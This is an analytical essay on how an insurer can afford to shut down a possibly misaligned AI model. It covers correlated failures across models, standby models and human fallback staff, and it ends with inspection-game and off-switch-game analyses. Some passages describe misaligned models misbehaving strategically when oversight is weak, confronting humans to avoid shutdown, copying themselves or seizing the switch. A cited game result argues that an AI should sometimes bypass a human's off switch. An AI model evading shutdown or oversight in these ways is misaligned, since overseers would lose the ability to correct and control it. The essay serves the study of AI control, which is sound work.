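Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In the same comparison of 349 models on another 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

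Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates their excess agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may both fall for the same trick question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one compares.

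A stricter study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and used other models' answers to the same questions to adjust for tempting answers. It scored shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. It also measured how alike two models' writing was by testing how much space a compression program could save by storing their answers together. The most alike pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the least alike 0.086. Similarity of meaning, which is what most people would notice, made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). An insurer can therefore roughly halve this kind of overlap by choosing well, but not by reading a few answers from each model and picking the one that seems most different.

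Computer code gives a clearer test because a program either passes or fails. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, running 48 programs on a million inputs. The programs were written in three programming languages by models from several vendors. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake when implementing the same two parts of the specification.

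Using several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two in a trio could usually outvote it. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

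Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Five programs voting together solved 91% of problems, compared with 88% for one program, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, that share was only 24%. The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, which makes a standby less useful because the main model is most likely to fail on those inputs.

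Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models overlapped less with other models, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The two studies measured overlap differently. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their failure rates would predict. An insurer can't tell from either paper which result applies to claims, but it can run both of its models on a few thousand closed claims and count the errors they share.

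None of these experiments measured misalignment. Two models could make very different arithmetic mistakes and still have learned the same bad habit from similar training, or make similar mistakes without sharing the habit.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose each of the insurer's models is unusable 5% of the time it is needed, because it is down, overloaded or under suspicion. If the failures are independent, both models are unusable at once 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

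If each model is unusable 5% of the time, and 30% of that time is due to causes that disable both, these common-cause failures alone make both models unusable 0.30 × 5% = 1.5% of the time. Each model's separate failures account for the remaining 3.5%, and these coincide about 0.035 × 0.035 = 0.12% of the time. Both models are therefore unusable about 1.6% of the time, more than six times the 0.25% expected if all failures were independent.

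| Share of failures with a common cause | Two models both unusable | Three models all unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 30% | 1.62% | 1.50% |
| 60% | 3.04% | 3.00% |

The last column assumes that a common cause disables all three models. At 30%, adding a third model that shares this weakness barely helps. The insurer would gain much more by replacing its second model with one that has less in common with the first, for example one from a different developer that runs on a different company's cloud.

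The average cost of a shutdown depends on how likely the standby is to be unusable when the main model has to stop. This chance is 5% if failures are independent, but 1.62/5, or about 32%, if 30% of failures are shared. At 32%, a shutdown costs an average of 0.68 × $5m + 0.32 × $40m, or about $16m, if a failed standby leaves the insurer as badly off as having none. The threshold rises from 1% to a little over 3%. This estimate is pessimistic, since many shared outages last hours and the $40m assumes 20 days. Still, an insurer that has counted on a 1% threshold may be much more reluctant to switch off the model than it expected.

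The 30% is an assumption, and Kim and colleagues' 60% can't replace it because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often one fails when the other does. The insurer can estimate the common share of ordinary errors from its closed claims. If each model gets 100 of 2,000 claims wrong, we would expect both to be wrong on five of the same claims if their errors were independent, and on about 32 if the common share were 30%. For outages, the insurer can compare the vendors' incident records. It has little evidence for misalignment, so it should try several values and check whether its plans still make sense.

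### Why vendors gain from switching costs

When changing suppliers is expensive, a supplier may offer a low price to win customers and raise it once they depend on the product. If moving to an equally good rival would cost an insurer $10m, its AI vendor can charge up to $10m more than the rival before the insurer gains by leaving. Vendors therefore have reason to make leaving expensive, for instance by offering agent tools that work only with their own models, or by storing an agent's memory in a form that customers can't export. Many such features are also useful, and a vendor can create lock-in without intending to.

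Lock-in may affect safety too. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the product. Evidence of harm is useful to the customer only if the customer can act on it, such as by leaving or demanding compensation. The model divides this ability by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. As s rises, the customer monitors less, so the vendor is less likely to face a penalty and spends less on prevention.

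In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 37% when s is 9 and 27% when s is 1. It falls to zero if independent auditors can also inspect the product. They chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has tested the model on real vendors. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives the insurer a reason to keep a standby, even one it never uses, because the vendor knows its customer can leave.

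### What financial regulators require

Banks and insurers already have to plan for losing important suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers. It has to identify alternatives and write, test and review a transition plan. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to plan for both an orderly exit and a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's collapse.

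These rules would push the fictional insurer towards a tested standby, since a contract it has never used is hard to present as a tested plan. But they deal mainly with suppliers that fail or relationships that end. The European law also requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. This would help in a commercial dispute like the Pentagon's, but not if the insurer suspects that the model is misaligned and wants the service to stop at once. An exit plan for an AI model should therefore also cover the case where the old model is unavailable from the first hour.

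### The case for a single vendor

A second model takes money and attention away from the first. Suppose the insurer can afford to have experts check 30,000 decisions. If all the decisions come from one model, the experts have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one claim in 10,000. If they check 15,000 from each of two models, the chance of seeing such a fault in a given model falls to about 78%. With only one model, the insurer's engineers can also learn its behavior better and fit prompts and tools to it without worrying whether they will work on another.

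When an insurer adds a second AI vendor, another company may hold its customers' medical records, and there is another set of access keys that could be stolen. The insurer may also lose volume discounts, and it has to pay for two integrations and two security reviews.

These are good reasons not to duplicate everything. A standby for the pricing program would probably be a waste, because that work can wait. But every day without the claims service costs $2m. If the insurer expects one shutdown every ten years, a standby that always worked would save it $35m each time and be worth up to $3.5m a year. If the two models share 30% of their failures, the average saving is about $24m per shutdown, or $2.4m a year. If a second model costs more than that to keep ready, or has too much in common with the first, the insurer might be better off spending the money on a fallback that isn't a language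 model.

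## Keeping people and non-AI systems able to take over

A second language model can fail along with the first or come under the same suspicion. People and rule-based software don't share a model's training and can keep working while every AI vendor is down, but they can rarely do everything the model did. At the fictional insurer, an adjuster handles about 25 claims a day, so replacing the model completely would take 400 adjusters. At $75,000 each, they would cost $30m a year, three-quarters of what the insurer would lose in one shutdown if it were unprepared. The insurer can afford only enough people to run a reduced service.

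### Choosing the reduced service

The insurer should rank claims by how much harm a delay would do. A family whose house has burned down needs somewhere to sleep tonight, while the owner of a cracked windscreen can wait. Handling the most urgent tenth, 1,000 claims a day, takes 40 adjusters. Suppose these claims account for half of the $2m the unprepared insurer loses each day, or $1,000 per claim, compared with about $111 for each of the other 9,000. If the adjusters handle the urgent tenth, the daily loss falls to $1m, the same as the prepared insurer's.

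The insurer needs a way to find urgent claims without the model. Reading 10,000 files at two minutes each would take the 40 adjusters more than eight hours and leave no time to settle any. The claim form should ask a few plain questions, such as whether anyone is hurt and whether the home is habitable, so that simple software can sort the claims by their answers.

Ordinary software can also settle some of the less urgent claims. Suppose the insurer normally refuses 5% of claims under $300. A program that paid every such claim without review would overpay by at most $15 per claim on average, much less than the $111 the insurer loses by leaving one unhandled. Dishonest customers would soon notice, so this would work for a few days but not for months.

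A reduced service can't last indefinitely either. If the law required a decision within 30 days, then after a month 9,000 old claims would reach their deadline every day, far more than 40 people can handle. The insurer would need to have restored or replaced the model by then.

### What the adjusters need

The adjusters need their own logins, the authority to approve payments, and current written procedures. When policy terms change, engineers have to update the model's system prompt, but the manual can go out of date because nobody reads it. After a few years, the prompt may contain the only complete version of the rules. The insurer can avoid this by keeping one rulebook written for people and requiring engineers to work from it when they change the prompt.

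The claim files must be readable without the model. The insurer should keep the original call recordings and photographs as well as the model's summaries of them, because otherwise its adjusters will depend on a system under suspicion. Every night, ordinary software should also export a list of open claims, with each customer's phone number, the amount and the deadline. Staff at the Pentagon went back to Excel for some of Claude's data searches, which is useful only if the data are in a format Excel can open.

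### Whether 40 people are worth $3m a year

The 40 adjusters cost $3m a year. When an alarm puts the suspicion at 5%, preparation saves the insurer $20m, because the insurer can switch the model off for $5m instead of bearing an expected loss of $25m. If the adjusters are the only cost of preparing, they pay for themselves when such alarms come more often than about once every seven years (3/20 = 0.15 times a year).

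The answer depends heavily on how serious the alarms are.

| Suspicion after the alarm | Cost to the unprepared insurer | Cost to the prepared insurer | Saving | Alarms a year needed to justify $3m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5m (leaves it on) | $2.5m (leaves it on) | none | no number is enough |
| 2% | $10m (leaves it on) | $5m | $5m | 0.6 |
| 5% | $25m (leaves it on) | $5m | $20m | 0.15 |
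| 10% | $40m | $5m | $35m | 0.09 |

This calculation overstates the adjusters' contribution because it attributes the whole difference between the two insurers to them. The prepared insurer also restores full service within two days, which requires a working standby model.

| Preparation at the fictional insurer | Shutdown cost (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | 8% |
| 40 adjusters, no standby model | $20m (20 days at $1m) | 4% |
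| Standby model, no adjusters | $7m (two days at $2m, plus $3m for switching) | 1.4% |
| Both | $5m | 1% |

The adjusters save only $2m per shutdown if the standby model works, but $20m if it fails, because they then cut the cost from $40m to $20m. In the earlier example where 30% of failures had a common cause, the standby was unusable in about 32% of shutdowns. The adjusters would therefore save an average of 0.68 × $2m + 0.32 × $20m, or about $7.8m, each time the insurer had to shut down regardless of cost. Such shutdowns would have to happen about once every two and a half years to justify spending $3m a year on the adjusters.

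So 40 people who only wait for an alarm are probably a poor investment for an insurer that already has a good second model. They are a better investment if they do useful work in the meantime. The insurer already needs experienced staff to recheck refusals and investigate samples of paid claims. If it would have paid for half of their time anyway, keeping them available costs only $1.5m a year and breaks even with half as many shutdowns.

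### Evidence from medicine on skill loss

All these figures assume that the adjusters can still handle 25 claims a day when the alarm comes. *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described how machines meant to improve on human abilities can also erode them. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* links this to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The automatic system handed control to the crew after a faulty speed reading, and the plane stalled. The accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

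The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that detects possible growths during the examination and used it on some days but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

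AI may not have caused the whole fall. The later patients differed somewhat from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured and still found a decline, but Zhou thinks unmeasured differences probably remain. Budzyń's team also didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which can strongly affect how many they find. Budzyń and Romańczyk said most of the doctors got worse, according to The Hospitalist, but Zhou notes that there were too few colonoscopies to analyse each doctor separately.

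A larger trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

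| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Among the experienced doctors, the difference between before and after could easily be due to chance, but the trial's margin of error also includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

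The two studies also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear some time after the AI is removed. That would not help at the start of a shutdown, because the insurer's adjusters have to do their best work on the first day without the model, when their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

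Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though they warn that doctors' normal improvement over that time could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found that those trained with AI did better. But six doctors is a very small sample, and learning with AI is different from losing an existing skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI itself causes lasting skill loss is weak, but the insurer shouldn't count on its adjusters performing as they used to.

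### Evidence from pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director works out which control movements are needed.)

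The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument failures and then gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

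*Flying the Needles* (2016) found that manual handling suffers too. When 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, deviated more from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two studies may be compatible, since Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude.

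Adjusters have to remember which rule applies, keep track of what is missing from a file, and notice when a story doesn't make sense. These skills are more like navigating a plane than handling its controls, and the pilots' results suggest that they are the most likely to fade. If each adjuster managed only 20 claims a day instead of 25, the team of 40 would handle 800 of the 1,000 urgent claims. The other 200 would cost the insurer $200,000 a day.

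### How much practice is enough

Skills fade at different speeds. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that emergency airway skills decline four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. How much people lose also varies across the studies it covers. In one, trainee surgeons completely lost a skill they had learned on a simulator and not used for six months. In another, anaesthetists trained on a simulator retained 80% of their airway skills.

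Most of that evidence comes from novices and recent graduates, and the insurer's adjusters may retain their skills better. But they might go seven years between alarms. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews linked longer gaps in practice to greater skill loss, but relied mostly on studies of short gaps. Retraining adjusters only every few years would leave gaps much longer than those usually studied, so practising every month or two would be safer.

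Practice on a simulator can slow the loss of a skill and help people regain it safely, according to *Surgery and technical skill decay*. In an experiment it describes, novices trained on a surgical simulator. Five months later they had slipped slightly on the simulator but had kept their improvement in operating on live pigs. The insurer's staff could practice in a similar way on old claims with known outcomes.

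The exercises need to vary. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Adjusters who always practise on the same 50 claims could likewise learn the answers without keeping the skill.

Supervising the model may not be enough practice either. The pilots' minds wandered more when the navigation computer was working, and those whose minds wandered most made more errors without it. An adjuster who approves the model's decisions all day could easily stop thinking about them. It would be better to have the adjuster decide before seeing the model's answer.

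Practising on real cases can hurt the people involved. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without, though Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference. On the review's figures, a doctor who practises without AI misses adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 100, so hospitals have good reason to use simulators where they can. A slower or slightly worse decision on a windscreen claim does less harm, so the insurer can practise on live claims.

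The 40 adjusters could handle 1,000 randomly chosen claims every day and switch to urgent claims after an alarm. This would keep them in practice, and the insurer could compare their decisions with the model's to estimate how often the model is wrong.

Alternatively, the insurer could train 200 employees from other departments and have each spend one day a week on claims. The practice would still take the time of 40 full-time workers, or about $3m a year. But after an alarm, all 200 could work on claims full-time and handle 5,000 a day. The insurer would lose about $0.56m a day on the remaining 5,000, or $11m over 20 days, compared with $20m with the 40 dedicated workers. Its threshold would be 2.2% without any second model. These figures leave out the cost of training 200 people and of the work they would drop during the emergency, so the real advantage is smaller. *Flying the Needles* similarly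 recommends that long-haul pilots spend some of their time on short-haul routes.

### Why organisations let fallbacks lapse

The insurer pays for its reserve every year but rarely benefits from it, and the benefit may come under a later manager. If alarms arrive at random, at an average of 0.15 a year, a manager who stays three years has a 64% chance of never seeing one. A manager who dismissed the 40 adjusters on taking the job would save $9m over the three years and probably leave before anyone needed them.

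Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Most alarms at a suspicion of 5% are false, so the unprepared insurer usually loses nothing by leaving the model on, while the prepared insurer spends $5m each time, on top of years of salaries. After several false alarms the unprepared insurer looks shrewd, because its mistake shows up only in the one case in 20 where the model is misaligned and leaving it on costs $500m on average.

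Skill loss is just as hard to see. Staff keep their jobs and titles, so the company still appears to have a fallback. Customers also bear part of the harm when a service stops, and a company that ignores their losses will spend too little on preventing those losses.

Competition adds to the pressure. If a rival dismisses its adjusters and cuts its prices, customers can see the lower price but not the greater risk. An insurer that keeps its adjusters may then lose business, which is a reason for regulators to step in.

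### Guidance for industrial equipment

The most detailed official advice concerns operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as dams, factories and waterworks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other American and allied agencies published it in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends that they:

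- install failsafes that return every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control
- set performance and safety limits below which the equipment falls back on non-AI systems
- add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and emergency procedures
- train staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses
- agree with equipment vendors on when AI features can be switched off, and keep control of the switch

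The guidance also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. If operators follow this advice, the older control system continues to handle safety, and withdrawing the model should be much easier. By contrast, an insurer that has moved every claim to a model no longer has an older system processing claims.

A performance limit would catch a model that drifts or breaks down, but it might not catch a misaligned model, which could perform very well until it did something harmful. Operators therefore also need a way to order a return to manual control on suspicion, even when every reading looks normal. The guidance is voluntary, so it does little to help a company whose competitors ignore it.

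### Perez's proposal for AI-independent fallbacks

In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a legal duty to keep essential services going when AI is interrupted. The duty would cover only a minimum level of service, set by rules for each sector. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients, a bank to authorise payments, and a water company to maintain supply. A regulator would need a similar plan so that it could still act without the systems it might order others to stop.

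Perez found that American continuity rules for health data, electricity and banking cover emergency operations and recovery, but do not require an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The European Union's AI Act says only that backup plans "may" be a way of making a system robust. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a way to move work to a backup system or an earlier version.

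Perez also proposes safeguards for when an attempt to stop an AI system fails. Equipment controlled by an AI agent would need a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to stop it safely, without a password or technical knowledge. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. People would be entitled to copies of their important medical and financial records, stored where no agent can reach them.

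The duty to maintain a minimum service would reduce the competitive pressure, since every insurer in a market would have to pay for a reserve. A minimum is also far cheaper than full service, at $3m a year instead of $30m for the fictional insurer. But a small firm might find even the minimum expensive, particularly if it never employed people to do the work its model does. It could perhaps share a reserve with other firms, though they would overwhelm the reserve if they all had to stop the same model at once.

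An institution could also easily appear to meet the duty without actually meeting it. Perez asks institutions to test the restoration of records, and people's skills need testing at least as much. A regulator could require the insurer to be able to settle its 1,000 most urgent claims within a day without AI, then visit unannounced and watch the adjusters work through that morning's claims.

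## Comparing cheap shutdown with a promise to act

So far, we have treated the fictional insurer's suspicion after an alarm as a fixed number, such as 5%. But that number should depend on how often misaligned models misbehave, and a misaligned model that expects a response may misbehave less. Alarms are then weaker evidence of misalignment, so the insurer has less reason to act on them. To compare a cheap shutdown with a promise to act, we therefore have to work out the insurer's and the model's choices together.

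### A game between the insurer and its model

Suppose the insurer's model has a 0.5% chance (π) of being misaligned. In each review period, a misaligned model either misbehaves or acts as a sound model would. The probability of an alarm is d = 80% if the model misbehaves and f = 2% if it doesn't. The insurer sees the alarm but not its cause, and decides whether to switch the model off. As before, H is $500m.

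If misaligned models never misbehaved, alarms would be equally common with both kinds of model, and an alarm would leave the suspicion at 0.5%. The expected harm of leaving the model on would be $2.5m, so neither the unprepared insurer (C = $40m) nor the prepared one (C = $5m) would act, but then a misaligned model could misbehave freely.

If misaligned models always misbehaved, an alarm would raise the suspicion to about 17% and the expected harm to $84m. Both insurers would then stop the model at every alarm, and a misaligned model would do better to behave.

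So neither pattern can last. Economists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in its only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, so some violations and some inspections always persist.

To find the equilibrium, let m be the probability that a misaligned model misbehaves. It then sets off an alarm with probability

x = m × d + (1 − m) × f.

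By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after an alarm is πx / (πx + (1 − π)f). The insurer is willing to stop at some alarms and ignore others only if this equals its shutdown threshold, t = C/H. Solving for x and then for m gives

x = f × t/(1 − t) × (1 − π)/π, and m = (x − f)/(d − f).

For the unprepared insurer, t is 0.08, so x is 0.02 × 0.087 × 199, or about 0.346, and m is 0.326/0.78, or about 42%. For the prepared insurer, m is 2.6%.

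| Shutdown cost (C) | Threshold (t) | Chance that a misaligned model misbehaves (m) |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | 1% | 2.6% |
| $10m | 2% | 8% |
| $20m | 4% | 19% |
| $40m | 8% | 42% |
| $60m | 12% | 67% |
| above about $84m | above about 17% | 100% |

When a shutdown is cheap, weak evidence is enough to justify it. Misaligned models therefore have to misbehave very rarely before the insurer will start to ignore alarms. Above about $84m, even an alarm from a model that always misbehaves if misaligned is too weak to act on, so the insurer never carries out the threat. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which forced intervention is too costly or impossible and the human can correct the AI only when it asks. (Below $2.5m, the insurer would do better to switch the model off without waiting for an alarm, so it shouldn't be running the model at all.)

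In equilibrium, how often the insurer stops the model after an alarm depends on the model's gain from misconduct, g, and its loss from being taken out of service, L. Misconduct raises the chance of an alarm by 78 percentage points. If the insurer stops the model after a share s of alarms, the gain from misconduct equals the expected added loss when s × 0.78 × L = g. If g is a fifth of L, s is about 26% for both insurers.

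The shutdown cost doesn't appear in that formula, and the model's gains and losses don't appear in the formula for m. So if the insurer made shutdown twice as bad for the model, it could stop at half as many alarms, but misaligned models would misbehave just as often. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same pattern for one AI that answers questions and another that audits the answers. In their equilibrium, how often the first AI behaves well depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. An overseer that wants less misconduct, and can't commit itself in advance, should therefore change its own costs.

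### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats H as the same whether or not the model misbehaves now, so a misaligned model that behaves this month is still expected to cost $500m later. At the opposite extreme, where a misaligned model does harm only if it misbehaves now, the equilibrium rates would be about 43% at the high cost and 5% at the low one, so the comparison between the two insurers still holds.

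A more doubtful assumption is that guaranteed shutdown would deter the model, which requires 0.78 × L to exceed g. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will prevent the switch from being pressed, while one that prefers what it expects to happen if it is shut down will cause the switch to be pressed. The threat of shutdown can deter only the first kind of agent, whose preference also gives it a reason to disable the switch.

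*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that nearly every misaligned agent would eventually confront humans to remove the threat of shutdown instead of behaving well. In its model, only confrontation is sure to prevent shutdown. This is partly true at the insurer too, because good behaviour doesn't prevent all alarms. If the insurer shut the model down at every alarm, a perfectly behaved model would have a 64% chance of at least one shutdown in 50 periods. But confrontation is attractive only if it might succeed. A claims model that runs on known hardware, with permissions an engineer can revoke, would probably fail and reveal its misalignment. The deterrence argument is much weaker for a model that could copy itself elsewhere or take control of the shutdown switch.

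Incentives can matter even if the model doesn't reason about any of this. Agarwal and colleagues say an AI has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it. Selection among models can have a similar effect. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. The misaligned variants spread unless the chance of detecting them, multiplied by the share of resources they lose when detected, is at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up. If aligned variants give up 10% and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, those caught must lose at least 20% of their resources.

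Training may never settle at the equilibrium, however. Agarwal and colleagues found that their equilibrium is not generally stable, so the two AIs' behaviour can keep shifting. They therefore argue for adjusting the rewards continually, and report that doing so cut hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52% in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The 42% and 2.6% therefore indicate the direction and rough size of the effect of C, but would be poor forecasts of any particular model's behaviour.

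### A promise to stop at every alarm

If the insurer commits to switching the model off at every alarm, and the model believes this, then under the assumptions above a misaligned model never misbehaves. This is better than either equilibrium figure, and it holds however much a shutdown costs.

Because misaligned models now behave, the first alarm is no evidence of which kind of model the insurer has, and its suspicion that the model is misaligned stays at 0.5%. Leaving the model on would cost $2.5m on average, while keeping the promise would cost the unprepared insurer $40m. The unprepared insurer would therefore gain $37.5m by breaking its word, and the prepared insurer would gain $2.5m.

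| Fictional insurer | C = $40m | C = $5m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a misaligned model misbehaves, without a promise | 42% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a promise the model believes | 0% | 0% |
| Gain from breaking the promise at an alarm | $37.5m | $2.5m |
| Average net cost of keeping the promise, per period | $0.75m | $0.05m |

Suppose the insurer deposits money with its regulator and loses the deposit if it ignores an alarm. The deposit has to exceed $37.5m for the unprepared insurer and $2.5m for the prepared one. The regulator also has to be willing to keep the deposit. If enforcing the promise would leave thousands of customers without claims payments for 20 days, the regulator may prefer to waive it, like the government that pays for flooded houses. A two-day interruption puts much less pressure on the insurer and the regulator, so a cheap shutdown makes a promise less necessary and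 much easier to keep.

When a promise to shut models down works, it looks pointless to the people keeping it, because no shutdown ever catches misconduct. Out of every 200 shutdowns, 199 interrupt a sound model and one interrupts a misaligned model that was behaving well.

Whether the rule wastes money depends on whether the promise prevents harm or only delays it. It only delays harm if a misaligned model that behaves well today will do the same damage later. If good behaviour today prevents the damage permanently, the average losses per period, excluding the cost of preparation, are as follows.

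| Fictional insurer | No promise | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|
| C = $40m | $1.08m | $0.80m |
| C = $5m | $0.13m | $0.10m |

On these figures, lowering the cost of shutdown helps much more than promising to act. A prepared insurer that makes no promise loses less than a sixth of what an unprepared insurer loses when it keeps its promise. The promise still helps a little whether or not the insurer is prepared.

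A less drastic promise would do better. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe "leadership", in which an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that the inspector can benefit from committing even to the same probability of inspecting as in the ordinary equilibrium, because the inspectee, who would otherwise sometimes break the law, then obeys it as long as inspections remain. Without the commitment, the inspector would have no reason to keep inspecting someone who always obeys.

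The insurer could similarly promise to stop at 30% of alarms, chosen by a lottery that outsiders can check. If g is a fifth of L, this is enough to deter the model and cuts the cost of keeping the promise by 70%. But the insurer has to guess g and L, and a 30% rule deters only gains of up to about 23% of L, compared with up to 78% if it stops at every alarm. Whenever the lottery picks an alarm, the unprepared insurer would still gain $37.5m by ignoring the result.

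Mohseni argues that commitments between humans and AI are most likely to work if people make them while they still have leverage, since later terms will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The insurer likewise has most leverage over its vendor and its own managers before the model goes live, so it should make its promise then.

### When the model knows more than the overseer

So far, the model has had only one piece of information that the insurer lacks, which is whether the model is misaligned. A model that has read every claim file may also have information about dangers and opportunities that its overseer can't see. Garber and colleagues studied this in their partially observable off-switch game, in which the AI and the human want the same outcome but each sees only part of the situation.

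In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the AI knows whether the available code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (1.0) | +3 | −5 |
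| New system (2.0) | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any code the AI asks about is modern, and refuses only when it would crash the computer. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, so the AI should sometimes bypass the off switch.

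A cheap shutdown reduces the incentive to bypass the person but doesn't remove it. In Garber and colleagues' example, the person can refuse without lowering the payoff, and bypassing the person still has an advantage of 0.75. If each refusal lowered the payoff by 0.8, always asking would yield 0.6 and the better policy 1.55, so the advantage would grow to 0.95.

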